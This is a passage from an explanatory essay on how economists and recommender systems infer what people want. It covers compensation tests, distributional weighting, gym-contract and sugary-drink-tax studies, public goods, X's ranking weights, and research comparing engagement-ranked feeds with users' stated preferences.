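Hicks was less comfortable with unpaid compensation than the test's reputation suggests. He wrote that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims" because reformers had usually not compensated the people they hurt. He did not think reformers should always pay, but he urged economists to consider each reform together with a compensation plan, and to subtract from the reform's gains any production lost because of the plan. He expected that many reforms with small gains would then fail the test.

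In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Suppose Adam and Eve would each rather have one loaf of bread and one bag of apples than two loaves or two bags.

| | Adam has | Eve has |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 loaves | 1 bag |
| After | 1 loaf | 2 bags |

The change hurts Adam and helps Eve. But Eve could give Adam one of her bags. She would then have what she started with, and he would have one of each, which he prefers to two loaves, so the change passes. Changing back would help Adam and hurt Eve. But Adam could then give Eve one of his two loaves. He would have one loaf, as he did before changing back, and she would have one of each, which she prefers to two bags, so changing back passes too.

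Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Samuelson thought this was still too lenient, because it compares particular distributions of goods. He wanted to compare every distribution possible before the change with every one possible after it, and few real policies meet that standard.

The reversals seem a weak reason to doubt a cost-benefit analysis of a single road, although *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that lawyers and philosophers have used them to question the method as a whole. *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law* explains that analysts can add up people's money gains without contradiction as long as the prices of goods relative to one another stay the same, and one road barely changes them. When relative prices do shift, as with a reform on the scale of the Corn Laws,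 analysts who add up compensating variations will generally approve both a move between two efficient outcomes and the move back. The entry concludes that applied economists have to hope the price changes are not too large and make "a leap of faith".

### Rich buyers and poor buyers

Even a consistent total in money would not be a total of welfare. Suppose a rich buyer offers 100 for the last heater and a poor buyer offers 60, so the rich buyer gets it. If a unit of money is worth three times as much to the poor buyer, her 60 represents as much benefit as 180 would to him. The heater then goes to the person who gains less from it, even though both buyers chose sensibly.

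The factor of three is an assumption that no purchase could confirm. Counting every unit of money equally is also an assumption. Hicks remarked that equal weights are just one possible set. He also noted that Alfred Marshall and Pigou, who did think different people's satisfactions could be compared, left the difference between a rich person's money and a poor person's out of their totals, though on their own principles they should probably have included it.

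Some governments have tried to account for an extra dollar being worth less to richer people. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies assess regulations, issued guidance that let agencies weight each group's gains and losses by (*y*/*m*)^(−ε). Here *y* is the group's typical income, *m* is the national median, and ε measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The office set ε at 1.4, so a dollar is weighted by about 2.6 if it goes to people on half the median income and by about 0.4 if it goes to people on twice the median.

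With these weights, whether the road passes depends on the incomes of the people who buy heaters. If the taxpayers have median incomes and the buyers have twice that, the gain of 70 shrinks to about 27 and the road fails. If the buyers instead have half the median income, the gain grows to about 185.

Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that weights correct a bias. The same benefit is valued at fewer dollars when a poor person receives it, so an unweighted analysis undercounts it. But researchers know little about what a dollar is worth to people with very low or very high incomes, and Equitable Growth concedes that its proposed income thresholds for the weights are arbitrary and sometimes change the result noticeably. The law professor Kip Viscusi, in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function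 Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function*, objects that the weights turn a test of efficiency into a means of redistribution. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) records that OMB withdrew its revised guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

Many economists accept the arithmetic about the heater and would still sell it to the rich buyer. Suppose a charity gives it to the poor buyer, who values it at 60, and the rich buyer, who values it at 100, then offers her 80 for it. Both would gain from the sale. A government that wants to help her should therefore give her money and let her decide what to do with it. Capping the price of heaters would discourage firms from making them, and much of the benefit would go to people who aren't poor.

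This is a good argument for paying her, but nobody paid her in the original sale, and she has neither the heater nor the 80. Governments also can't redistribute money without waste. In theory they could reach any distribution efficiently with lump-sum transfers, which depend on nothing that people can change. But they don't know enough about people to set such transfers, so they tax earnings, which gives people less reason to earn. Agencies that write safety rules usually have no power over taxes at all. Defenders sometimes reply that over many decisions everyone gains from some and loses from others, but if every decision is weighted by money, the same people will tend to lose.

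### Harm to others and harm to oneself

The price of petrol covers the refinery's costs but not the harm that exhaust fumes do to people beside the road. Economists call such harm an externality. Demand for petrol doesn't reflect it, because the people breathing the fumes are not the ones buying the fuel. Pigou proposed a tax equal to the harm, so that drivers would buy only the petrol that is worth its full cost.

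Economists have extended this remedy to internalities, where the harm falls on the buyer. Suppose a man would pay 5 for a sugary drink, but only 3 if he properly weighed its effect on his health. At a price of 4, he buys it. Measured consumer surplus rises by 1, but he is worse off by 1. A tax of 2 would raise the price to 6, and he would not buy it.

The same tax would stop a woman who has already thought about her health and values the drink at 5, and she would lose a real gain of 1. Whether the tax does more good than harm therefore depends on how large the mistakes are among the people who buy less because of it. Economists can't distinguish a mistake from a preference by looking at purchases alone, so they need other evidence of the mistakes.

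### Gym members who stayed at home

Gyms that offer several contracts provide unusually good evidence, because their records show both what members paid for and what they used. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England clubs. At two of the clubs, customers without a discount could buy a ten-visit pass for $100 or pay a monthly fee of up to $85 for unlimited visits. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled. Members could also buy a year for the price of ten months, and that contract ended unless they signed up again.

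The 866 people who chose the monthly contract and paid at least $70 a month averaged 4.4 visits a month in their first six months. They paid about $17 a visit, when a pass would have cost $10 a visit, and 80% of them would have saved money by buying passes for the same number of visits. Those who joined early in the study lost an average of $614 of the $1,423 they paid over their whole membership.

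An economist who saw only the gym's contracts would have inferred from revealed preference that members who paid $75 a month, when visits cost $10 each, planned to go at least seven or eight times a month. That is nearly twice as often as they actually went.

A desire for commitment could explain why members overpaid, but not why they took so long to cancel. A person who expects to be lazy might choose a flat fee on purpose, since each visit then costs nothing at the door and is harder to refuse. If so, the extra $7 a visit bought commitment, and the contract was a sound choice. But on average, 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187, and a fifth of members let at least four months go by, even though they could cancel by sending a note or telling the front desk.

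DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long people would take to cancel a gym membership if they overweight the present, multiplying every later benefit by a factor β below 1. People who know they do this would cancel within about two weeks on average, even if they still visit now and then. Those who expect more willpower tomorrow keep putting it off, and with a β of about 0.7 the model reproduces the observed delay of over 60 days.

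Members might instead have been paying for flexibility, since the monthly contract costs more over a year than the annual one but lets people quit at any time. Yet monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to stay enrolled beyond the first year, even though annual members had come more often at the start. Paying for an option and never using it can be sensible, as with insurance, but it is harder to see the sense in paying for the right to quit and then staying enrolled for months after one has stopped going.

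Overconfidence is a better explanation. In a small survey at a Californian shopping mall, gym users expected to go 9.5 times on average in the following month, while members in the New England records averaged 4.2. These were different people, so the comparison is suggestive at best. When the researchers asked 48 people at the mall to imagine going five times a month, 30 preferred passes and 18 preferred the monthly fee. Some of those 18 may have wanted a commitment to exercise, or disliked paying each time.

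To check whether customers hadn't heard about paying per visit, DellaVigna and Malmendier looked at 1,566 members whose health insurer had told them in writing that they could pay $6 a visit. These members had still chosen the monthly contract, and paid $10.31 a visit. This rules out ignorance of the cheaper option, but DellaVigna and Malmendier accept that pressure from sales staff at the front desk could explain much of what they found.

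The $614 measures lost money, not lost welfare. The calculation assumes that members would have gone just as often with passes. If a $10 charge per visit would have kept some of them at home, part of the membership fee bought extra exercise. But members who started on the annual contract lost no money on average compared with using passes, which suggests that much of the waste came from contracts that renewed automatically.

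### A tax on sugary drinks

In a 2019 study of sugary drinks, Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky surveyed American households whose grocery purchases a market research company was already recording. The survey tested people's knowledge of nutrition and asked whether they drank more sugary drinks than they should. Among households with similar incomes and tastes, those with less knowledge or less self-control bought more. The economists used dietitians and nutritionists as their model of well-informed consumers, and estimated that the average household would buy 31 to 37% fewer sugary drinks if it had a nutritionist's knowledge and perfect self-control.

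To turn this into a tax, they had to express the mistake in money. Suppose drinks cost 4 cents an ounce, a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by 1.5%, and people would buy 30% less if they made no mistakes. A price rise of 20%, or 0.8 cents an ounce, would also cut purchases by 30%, so the mistake is worth 0.8 cents an ounce. The economists added the medical costs that drinkers pass on to others and adjusted for the burden on the poor to get a national tax of 1 to 2.1 cents an ounce. In a companion overview, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky conclude that taxes on sugary drinks raise welfare, and that the best national rate may be higher than one cent an ounce, the rate in most American cities that have such a tax.

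The estimate depends on what the survey measured. People who don't much like cola can report good self-control around it, so a difference in taste can look like a difference in willpower. The economists adjusted for how much people said they liked the drinks, but such adjustments are never complete. Their standard is a form of considered preference, which they infer from how other people behave. However, some buyers may know as much about nutrition as a nutritionist and still want the cola.

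Poor households pay more of the tax. In the 2019 study, the poorest bought about twice as much per adult as households earning over $100,000. They also made larger mistakes by the study's measure, so they stood to gain more from drinking less. But households that don't cut back pay the tax without getting this benefit.

The economists who would sell the heater to the rich buyer recommend returning the money through the income tax. In *Regressive Sin Taxes*, an earlier paper, Lockwood and Taubinsky find that whether this would discourage work depends on why the poor drink more sugary drinks. If people buy fewer of them whenever their income goes up, a drinks tax slightly rewards earning more, because people who earn more then pay less of it. The government can raise income taxes on high earners and lower them for low earners by just enough to cancel that reward, leaving nobody with less reason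 to work than before the drinks tax. But if low earners simply like the drinks more and would keep buying them after a pay rise, the drinks tax offers no such reward, and the same change in income tax would discourage work. It would also discourage work if people didn't think about the drinks tax when deciding how much to work.

### Goods that nobody can buy alone

For some goods, there are almost no purchases to study. Suppose three neighbours are considering a street light that costs 90. It is worth 60 to the first, 40 to the second and 10 to the third, a total of 110, so they should install it. But all three can use the light no matter who pays for it, so each would rather let the others pay. Economists call goods like this public goods.

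The council could ask each neighbour what the light is worth and divide the cost in proportion to their answers. If everyone is honest, the first neighbour pays about 49. If she says 45 instead of 60, the answers still add up to more than 90, so she gets the light and pays about 43. The others have the same reason to understate, and if the total falls below 90, nobody gets the light. Charging everyone 30 doesn't make them honest either, because the first two would gain by exaggerating and the third by claiming the light was worthless to him.

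In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke published a scheme that removes the reason to lie. Each neighbour pays 30 for the light, and anyone whose answer changes the decision also pays for the net loss this causes the others. After paying 30 each, the first neighbour would be 30 better off with the light, the second 10 better off, and the third 20 worse off. Without the first neighbour's answer, the council would not install the light, because the other two would be 10 worse off overall. She therefore pays an extra 10. She can't reduce that charge by understating, because it depends only on the others' answers. If she understates by enough to avoid it, she loses a light that would have left her 20 better off.

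Clarke's scheme fails if neighbours coordinate their answers, and governments have hardly ever used it. They mostly rely on surveys, in which people can name any sum because they won't have to pay it, or on the effects of public goods on prices in other markets, such as the higher price of houses beside a park. House prices are real payments, but they mainly reflect what the park is worth to people who can afford to live near it.

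## How do recommender systems infer wants from clicks and viewing time?

Most online feeds are free, so the companies that run them cannot use prices to work out what a post is worth to a user. Instead, they record whether each user clicked, liked, replied to or scrolled past each post, and how many seconds they spent on it. They use these records to predict what the user will do next, and put the posts with the most promising predictions at the top.

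### From logged behaviour to a ranked feed

The social network X offers the most detailed public example. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released the working code behind its default feed on 13 August 2026, including the real ranking weights. When a user opens the app, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the network, according to *x algorithm*, a copy of X's documentation. A model estimates how likely the user is to take each of many actions on each post, such as liking it, replying, copying the link or blocking the author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions per post.

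The model learns from records of how users reacted to posts they saw. During training, the software compares the model's predicted chance of an action, such as a reply, with what the user did, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. This doesn't require knowing whether the user was glad to have seen the post. After enough examples, the model can predict a user's reactions to a post they have never seen, based on how people with similar histories reacted to similar posts.

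To rank posts, the software multiplies the predicted chance of each user action by that action's weight and adds up the results. A like might have a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 20.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64 |

Post B ranks first, though the user is less than half as likely to like it as post A. It would rank first with any reply weight above 3. If there is also a 1% chance that the user will mark post B "not interested", an action with a weight of −40, its score falls by 0.40 and post A ranks first.

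X's software then adjusts the scores. If several posts by the same author are candidates for the feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. A post from an account the user doesn't follow loses a quarter of its score. The software may also move one little-seen post up to around fifteenth place to give it a chance to attract reactions. These rules are decisions about what a good feed looks like and aren't inferred from what a particular user did.

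Companies usually test a proposed change by randomly assigning some users to the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's, a method known as A/B testing. If people spend longer on the new version, the company has a reason to adopt it. Engineers then retrain the model on users' logged reactions.

A recommender system's logs contain reactions only to the posts it showed. If it never shows a woman any poetry, retraining can't directly establish whether she would have loved it, so the system has to estimate her interest from data on similar people. An economist studying a shopper at least knows from the prices which other baskets the shopper could have bought, whereas a feed company knows which posts it showed but often not which ones the user noticed.

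### What the weights measure

In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called meaningful social interactions. It gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30, according to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2021. An internal TikTok document that *The New York Times* obtained the same year contained a simplified formula that added up weighted predictions of likes, comments and playing time.

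In 2023, Twitter (now X) first published the weights its algorithm gives to different kinds of engagement. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already updated the file of weights once, and *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists weights that make a reply worth 27 likes instead of 54.

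X has kept changing them since the 2026 release. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracked the changes up to early December.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply, if user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

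Each weight multiplies the predicted chance of an action, so the weights alone don't show how much each action adds to a post's score. Antipov's headline that copying a link is worth 40 likes and a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes both compare only the weights. But people copy links far less often than they like things. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a typical post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the two predictions add nearly the same amount to its score, 0.025 and 0.020. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that one reason given in the code for the size of the weights is that rare actions need large ones to affect the ranking at all.

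Even after allowing for rarity, someone has to decide how much a reply should matter compared with a like. Users' behaviour cannot settle that, just as Ann's and Ben's rankings could not settle how to add up their wants. At X, the penalty for "not interested" rose by 29% between August and December, but the weight on a like rose by 42%, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79. Users' dislike of unwanted posts probably did not change in the same way over those four months.

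The actions are ambiguous too, because people reply both to posts that delight them and to posts that infuriate them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's feed fills up with posts that infuriate people. X appears to accept that some replies are poor evidence of what people want. It has begun to label posts designed to attract replies, and it says a labelled post earns no points for the replies it is likely to get, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that this rule was switched on.

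### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) uses a fictional pantry that records what you eat and orders more of it to show how a good prediction can serve someone badly. The pantry's makers have no reason to exploit you, since they want you to enjoy it for years so that you buy another or recommend it to friends. In many ways you do enjoy it, because you never run out of milk and it sometimes orders a sample of something new that you end up liking.

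Suppose your pantry restocks itself based on how quickly you eat each food. You can't leave Doritos alone once they are in front of you, so you used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records how quickly those bags disappear and orders bigger ones, then more of the bigger ones. You eat them all, as it predicted, but you are eating far more Doritos than you want to.

The makers' data would have been enough if they had wanted only to increase eating, but they wanted to satisfy you, which depends on a state of mind that the data do not contain. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to the mental state that produced it. They compare the designer to a submarine commander who cannot see out and has only sonar. A sonar reading is the time a pulse of sound takes to come back. To turn it into a distance,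 the crew has to know how fast sound travels in the surrounding water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. At 1,500 metres a second, an echo that returns after two seconds comes from an object 1,500 metres away. If the crew didn't know the speed, sending a million more pulses could help them measure the time more precisely but not work out the distance.

With more clicks, a feed company can predict the next one better, but that click may still come from interest, habit or irritation. Armstrong and Mindermann's crisp-eater posed the same problem. Kleinberg and Mullainathan want to use psychology to supply the missing assumptions. Psychologists know a fair amount about when people act on impulse or without thinking, and a designer could use this to decide which clicks to trust less.

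Kleinberg and Mullainathan find the same confusion in software that reads X-rays. Engineers usually train it on radiologists' past diagnoses, so it learns what a radiologist would say. Hospitals want what a radiologist would say when thinking clearly, but some studies suggest that errors are up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. They knew of no such software that allowed for fatigue. As far as they could tell, developers didn't even record how long the radiologist had been working.

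The sonar comparison makes psychology seem a little more testable than it is. Engineers can check the speed of sound by timing an echo from a wall at a known distance, but nobody has a known want against which to test a theory of clicking. The closest substitute is to ask people what they want, and they may not know or may give the answer that sounds best. Still, a rough correction for impulse could well be better than none, and a company that makes no correction is in effect assuming that impulse doesn't matter.

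### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model to find out how far a well-meaning company could go wrong. They deliberately left out profit. The company in the model wants only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

Each user has two selves. The impulsive one, which the model calls system 1, reacts to the item on the screen. The forward-looking one, system 2, decides whether to visit in the first place and when to leave, whenever it gets the chance. Four numbers describe a visit:

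- *v* is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self, as long as she still wants more.
- *W* is what she would have got from spending that time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, in which case she goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

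A visit has two parts. In the first, the user still wants more. This part lasts *L* items on average, where *L* = 1 + *qL*, because she sees one item and then has probability *q* of being back where she started. So *L* = 1/(1 − *q*). She gains *v* from each of these items and gives up *W* to see it.

In the second part she has had enough but may be unable to stop. With chance *p* the last item hooked her and she sees another, which may hook her in turn, so the average length *M* satisfies *M* = *p*(1 + *M*), which gives *M* = *p*/(1 − *p*). Each of these items costs her *W* and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts together, we get:

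- expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)
- expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness lowers the first and raises the second. If *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.5, every item she wants leaves her 0.5 better off.

| *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 14/15 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

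In the top four rows, the company makes its content steadily more moreish, while in the bottom row it makes the content interesting for longer. Both changes lead users to stay for 15 items, but with the first they end up getting nothing out of the visit, and with the second they get 50% more than they did at the start. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell which change it has made.

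If *p* rises above 5/6, a visit leaves the user worse off than staying away, so she stops coming. The company sees her visits grow from 10 items to 15, which looks like success, until she deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users of social media quit "cold turkey". They also prove that when only moreishness can vary, the level that makes visits longest always leaves the user with no net benefit, because as long as she still gains something from her visits, the company can lengthen them by making the content slightly harder to put down.

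### When longer visits are better

Things that are hard to put down are often good, so companies need not make feeds dull. In the model, value (*v*) can rise with moreishness (*p*). Suppose *q* is 0.9 and *v* is 1.5 + 0.4*p*. When *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, utility rises from 5 to 6, because better items more than make up for the one extra item the user didn't want. Utility then falls to 4.2 when *p* is 0.8 and to zero when *p* is about 0.9, where visits are longest, at between 18 and 19 items. Time on the app is therefore a fair guide to welfare over the first part of this range and a bad one over the rest.

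Viewing time can mislead even when nobody is hooked. If someone wants to fix a tap, a series of twenty videos may hold her attention twice as long as a series of ten but help her less, because each video tells her less. With *p* at 0 and *q* at 0.95 she watches 20 items, but if each is worth only 1.2 she gains 4 in all, compared with 5 from the shorter series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, within the model, the content that keeps users longest can fail to serve them best only if it is more moreish, or if it holds their interest longer while giving them less per item.

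A second theorem shows that maximising the time users spend comes close to maximising their welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, and moreish content to junk food.

Offering more choice can also either help or harm users. A page with more thumbnails gives the forward-looking self more to choose from, but it also makes it more likely that something catches the impulsive self first. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, a page of five has a 67% chance. In an extended version of the model, the number of options that keeps users longest tends to be larger than the number that is best for them, although Kleinberg and colleagues give an example of the reverse. In standard theory, by contrast, an extra option never harms shoppers, because they are free to ignore it.

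The model relies on strong assumptions. Items are independent draws from one pool, so the feed does not change during a visit, and using the app does not form habits or alter tastes. More importantly, the forward-looking self's preferences count as the real ones. A model cannot justify that choice, and anyone who thinks an idle evening can be a good one may want to give the impulsive self's preferences some weight.

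The user also has to judge correctly, before each visit, how much she will get out of it. Otherwise she may never quit. At *p* = 0.9, she sees 19 items and loses 4 by visiting, but if she believes *p* is 0.5, she expects to gain 4 and keeps coming back. The gym members kept paying for months after their last visit, which suggests that people can be this wrong about themselves. But someone who opens an app every day has far more chances to learn than someone who signs one gym contract. If users do misjudge themselves, the company may never see the drop in visits that should warn it.

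### Data that would tell the cases apart

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that a company could collect. For example, it could ask people how many items they had wanted to see. In the model, the wanted number is 1/(1 − *q*) and the actual number is larger by *p*/(1 − *p*), so if people wanted 10 and saw 14, the difference of 4 implies that *p* is 0.8. This is an inversion like sonar's, because the company uses a theory of how people behave to infer something it could not observe from an answer and a count. But the company should not just minimise regret. Someone who never visits has no regret, and in the example where value rose with moreishness, the best feed was one that the user sometimes watched for too long.

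Satisfaction surveys can also help, particularly if a company compares answers after short and long visits. If satisfaction rises with visit length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, and Kleinberg and colleagues recommend using them to find out how far to trust clicks rather than to replace them. X's code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for a survey, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

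A company can learn something from its traffic figures alone if it counts the people who stay away. Suppose that *q* is 0.9 and *v* is 1.5 as before, and that half of the users have slightly better things to do, with a *W* of 1.1 instead of 1. When *p* is 0, everyone visits and sees 10 items. When *p* rises to 0.8, that half stop coming, because a visit would now leave them 0.4 worse off than staying away. The others see 14 items. The average number of items per visit therefore rises by 40%, but the average per user, including those who left, falls from 10 to 7.

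Small design changes can act as experiments. If the app suggests a break and many people leave at once, they were probably hooked, since people who were enjoying themselves would carry on. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science lessons, the gossip is probably more moreish. These conclusions depend on a guess about how a suggested break or autoplay affects people, which may well be right but can't be derived from the logs.

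### What it costs users to steer a feed

Users who understand roughly how a feed works can try to change what it recommends by ignoring some of its recommendations. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) extends the two-selves model to ask when this is worth the effort. In one example, a woman opens a music app at work, wanting something calm. She also likes a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. She decides whether to play what the app recommends, but once a song is on, her impulsive self decides how long to listen, and she listens longer to the singer. The app maximises listening time. If enough other people really want the singer, the app will keep recommending the singer to her too, unless she refuses to play those songs.

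Refusing the singer is a sacrifice, because she would enjoy the singer more than silence. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her, the singer 8 and silence 0. If she always accepts, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses once and the app correctly infers that she prefers calm music, she gets 0 now and 10 every time after that. If she values each recommendation at γ times the one before it, refusing is better only if 10γ is more than 8, so γ has to be above 0.8.

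Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the listener takes into account. With these numbers it must be more than 5, and in general more than *b*/(*b* − *a*), where *b* is the value of what she wants and *a* is the value of what tempts her. If the singer were worth 9 to her, she would have to look more than 10 recommendations ahead, but if the singer were worth 2, only slightly more than one. So users need the most patience to correct a feed that is only slightly wrong. Users without that patience accept every song, and in the app's records they look like satisfied fans of the singer.

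With a dislike button, she gives up less, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose pressing it takes 1 off the value of the round to her, and the singer holds her for twice as long as calm music does. She can now signal her preference without refusing the singer outright. As long as she accepts the singer a little less than half the time, the app still gains more by playing calm music. Her first round is then worth about 3 (half of 8, minus 1) instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

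Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm already has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. Real users have to find out by trial and error whether a button has any effect. Twitter's 2023 weights gave them some reason to try. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that negative feedback counted heavily and that spending a little time giving it could improve a feed.

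Steering also makes the logs harder to interpret. When the woman refuses the singer, an observer who takes her choices at face value would wrongly conclude that she prefers silence. Some people also click on behalf of others. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Many systems predict one person's tastes from those of similar people, and when data are limited they can miss a small group's tastes altogether. Fedorova and colleagues show that if enough mainstream users pretend to like a niche item, the system can start recommending it to the minority who really do, without making anyone's recommendations worse. They found a similar benefit in a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads. The pretended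 interest also counts as engagement, so users who mean it as a protest still benefit a company that maximises engagement.

Users would not need to send such signals if they could change the ranking themselves. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced in September 2026. MySky lets people see how it ranks posts and change the ranking directly.

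## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

People scrolling through a feed can't see what a different ranking would have shown them, so they can't easily judge whether theirs serves them well. Most researchers outside the companies who study this ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the posts in their feeds, then compare those posts with what the same people would have seen under another ranking. Much of this work is about Twitter, now X, because its users can switch to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts they follow.

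### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it (yes, no or indifferent).

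Overall, users wanted the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the answers vary from tweet to tweet). If the answers followed a bell curve, users would want a random tweet from the ranked feed more than a random one from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 55 times in 100 under the same assumption. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, even though it gave them hardly any more of what they said they wanted.

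Political tweets in the ranked feed were also more likely to express anger (62%, compared with 52% in the chronological feed) and hostility to the other political side (46%, compared with 38%). After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about their political opponents. The ranked feed made readers a little happier (by 0.12 standard deviations), but it also made them sadder, more anxious and, above all, angrier (by 0.27). Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, since Twitter wants its users to come back.

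The ranked feed was angrier than the chronological feed, which already reflects people's choices about whom to follow. So although someone who follows furious commentators may want a furious feed, those choices can't easily explain the extra anger. The volunteers were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is not much like scrolling. They also had no chance to say whether they would have preferred tweets that appeared in neither feed.

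### Values, replies and the partisan gap

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with users' basic values, which are more general than opinions about tweets. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers asked 715 American X users how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. They then used a language model to judge which values the posts in those users' feeds expressed. Looking only at posts from accounts a user followed, they worked out which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

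The study compared each user's ranking of the values with X's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Users' values correlated moderately with those in posts from the accounts they followed, at 0.30, but the correlation with the values that X's ranking promoted was −0.15. X was more likely to show posts that expressed respect for rules, social order and tradition, and less likely to show posts that expressed caring or dependability. Users didn't notice how poor the match was, and on average both Democrats and Republicans thought the promoted posts slightly fitted their values.

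The mismatch was much larger for Democrats.

| How well people's values matched those in… | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

When Epstein and colleagues repeated the comparison, the figure for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

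They suspect that replies explain much of this. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to posts they object to, and X gave predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes. Someone who argues with a post he hates will see more posts like it and argue with some of those too. If Democrats do this more often than Republicans, their feeds will drift further from their values.

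The evidence for this explanation is thin. Epstein and colleagues recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They also found that the most popular posts across X fitted Republicans' values better, which could produce a partisan gap even if nobody replied in anger. They say that their explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes a post in which Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, conceded that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait (posts that provoke anger). Bier said that in July 2026 X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X has largely fixed the problem found in the 2024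 results.

People's values can also differ from what they want to read. A woman who cares most about other people may still want to hear about crime in her city, and she may learn about it from a post that expresses concern for public order. Calling X's feed a failure based on these numbers assumes that people want posts to express their own values.

### Fast reactions and slow choices

Replying in anger takes little thought. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) argue that the amount of thought behind a choice matters in other cases too. People are typically more prejudiced when they decide quickly than when they deliberate, so a program that learns from quick decisions should pick up more of their prejudice.

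The researchers began with a laboratory experiment in which they randomly assigned some participants to choose in a rush. Rushed participants favoured their own group more, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The researchers then used the choices to train a program that ranked movie reviews. The program was more biased when trained on the rushed choices than on the unrushed ones, and its bias was even easier to detect than the participants' own.

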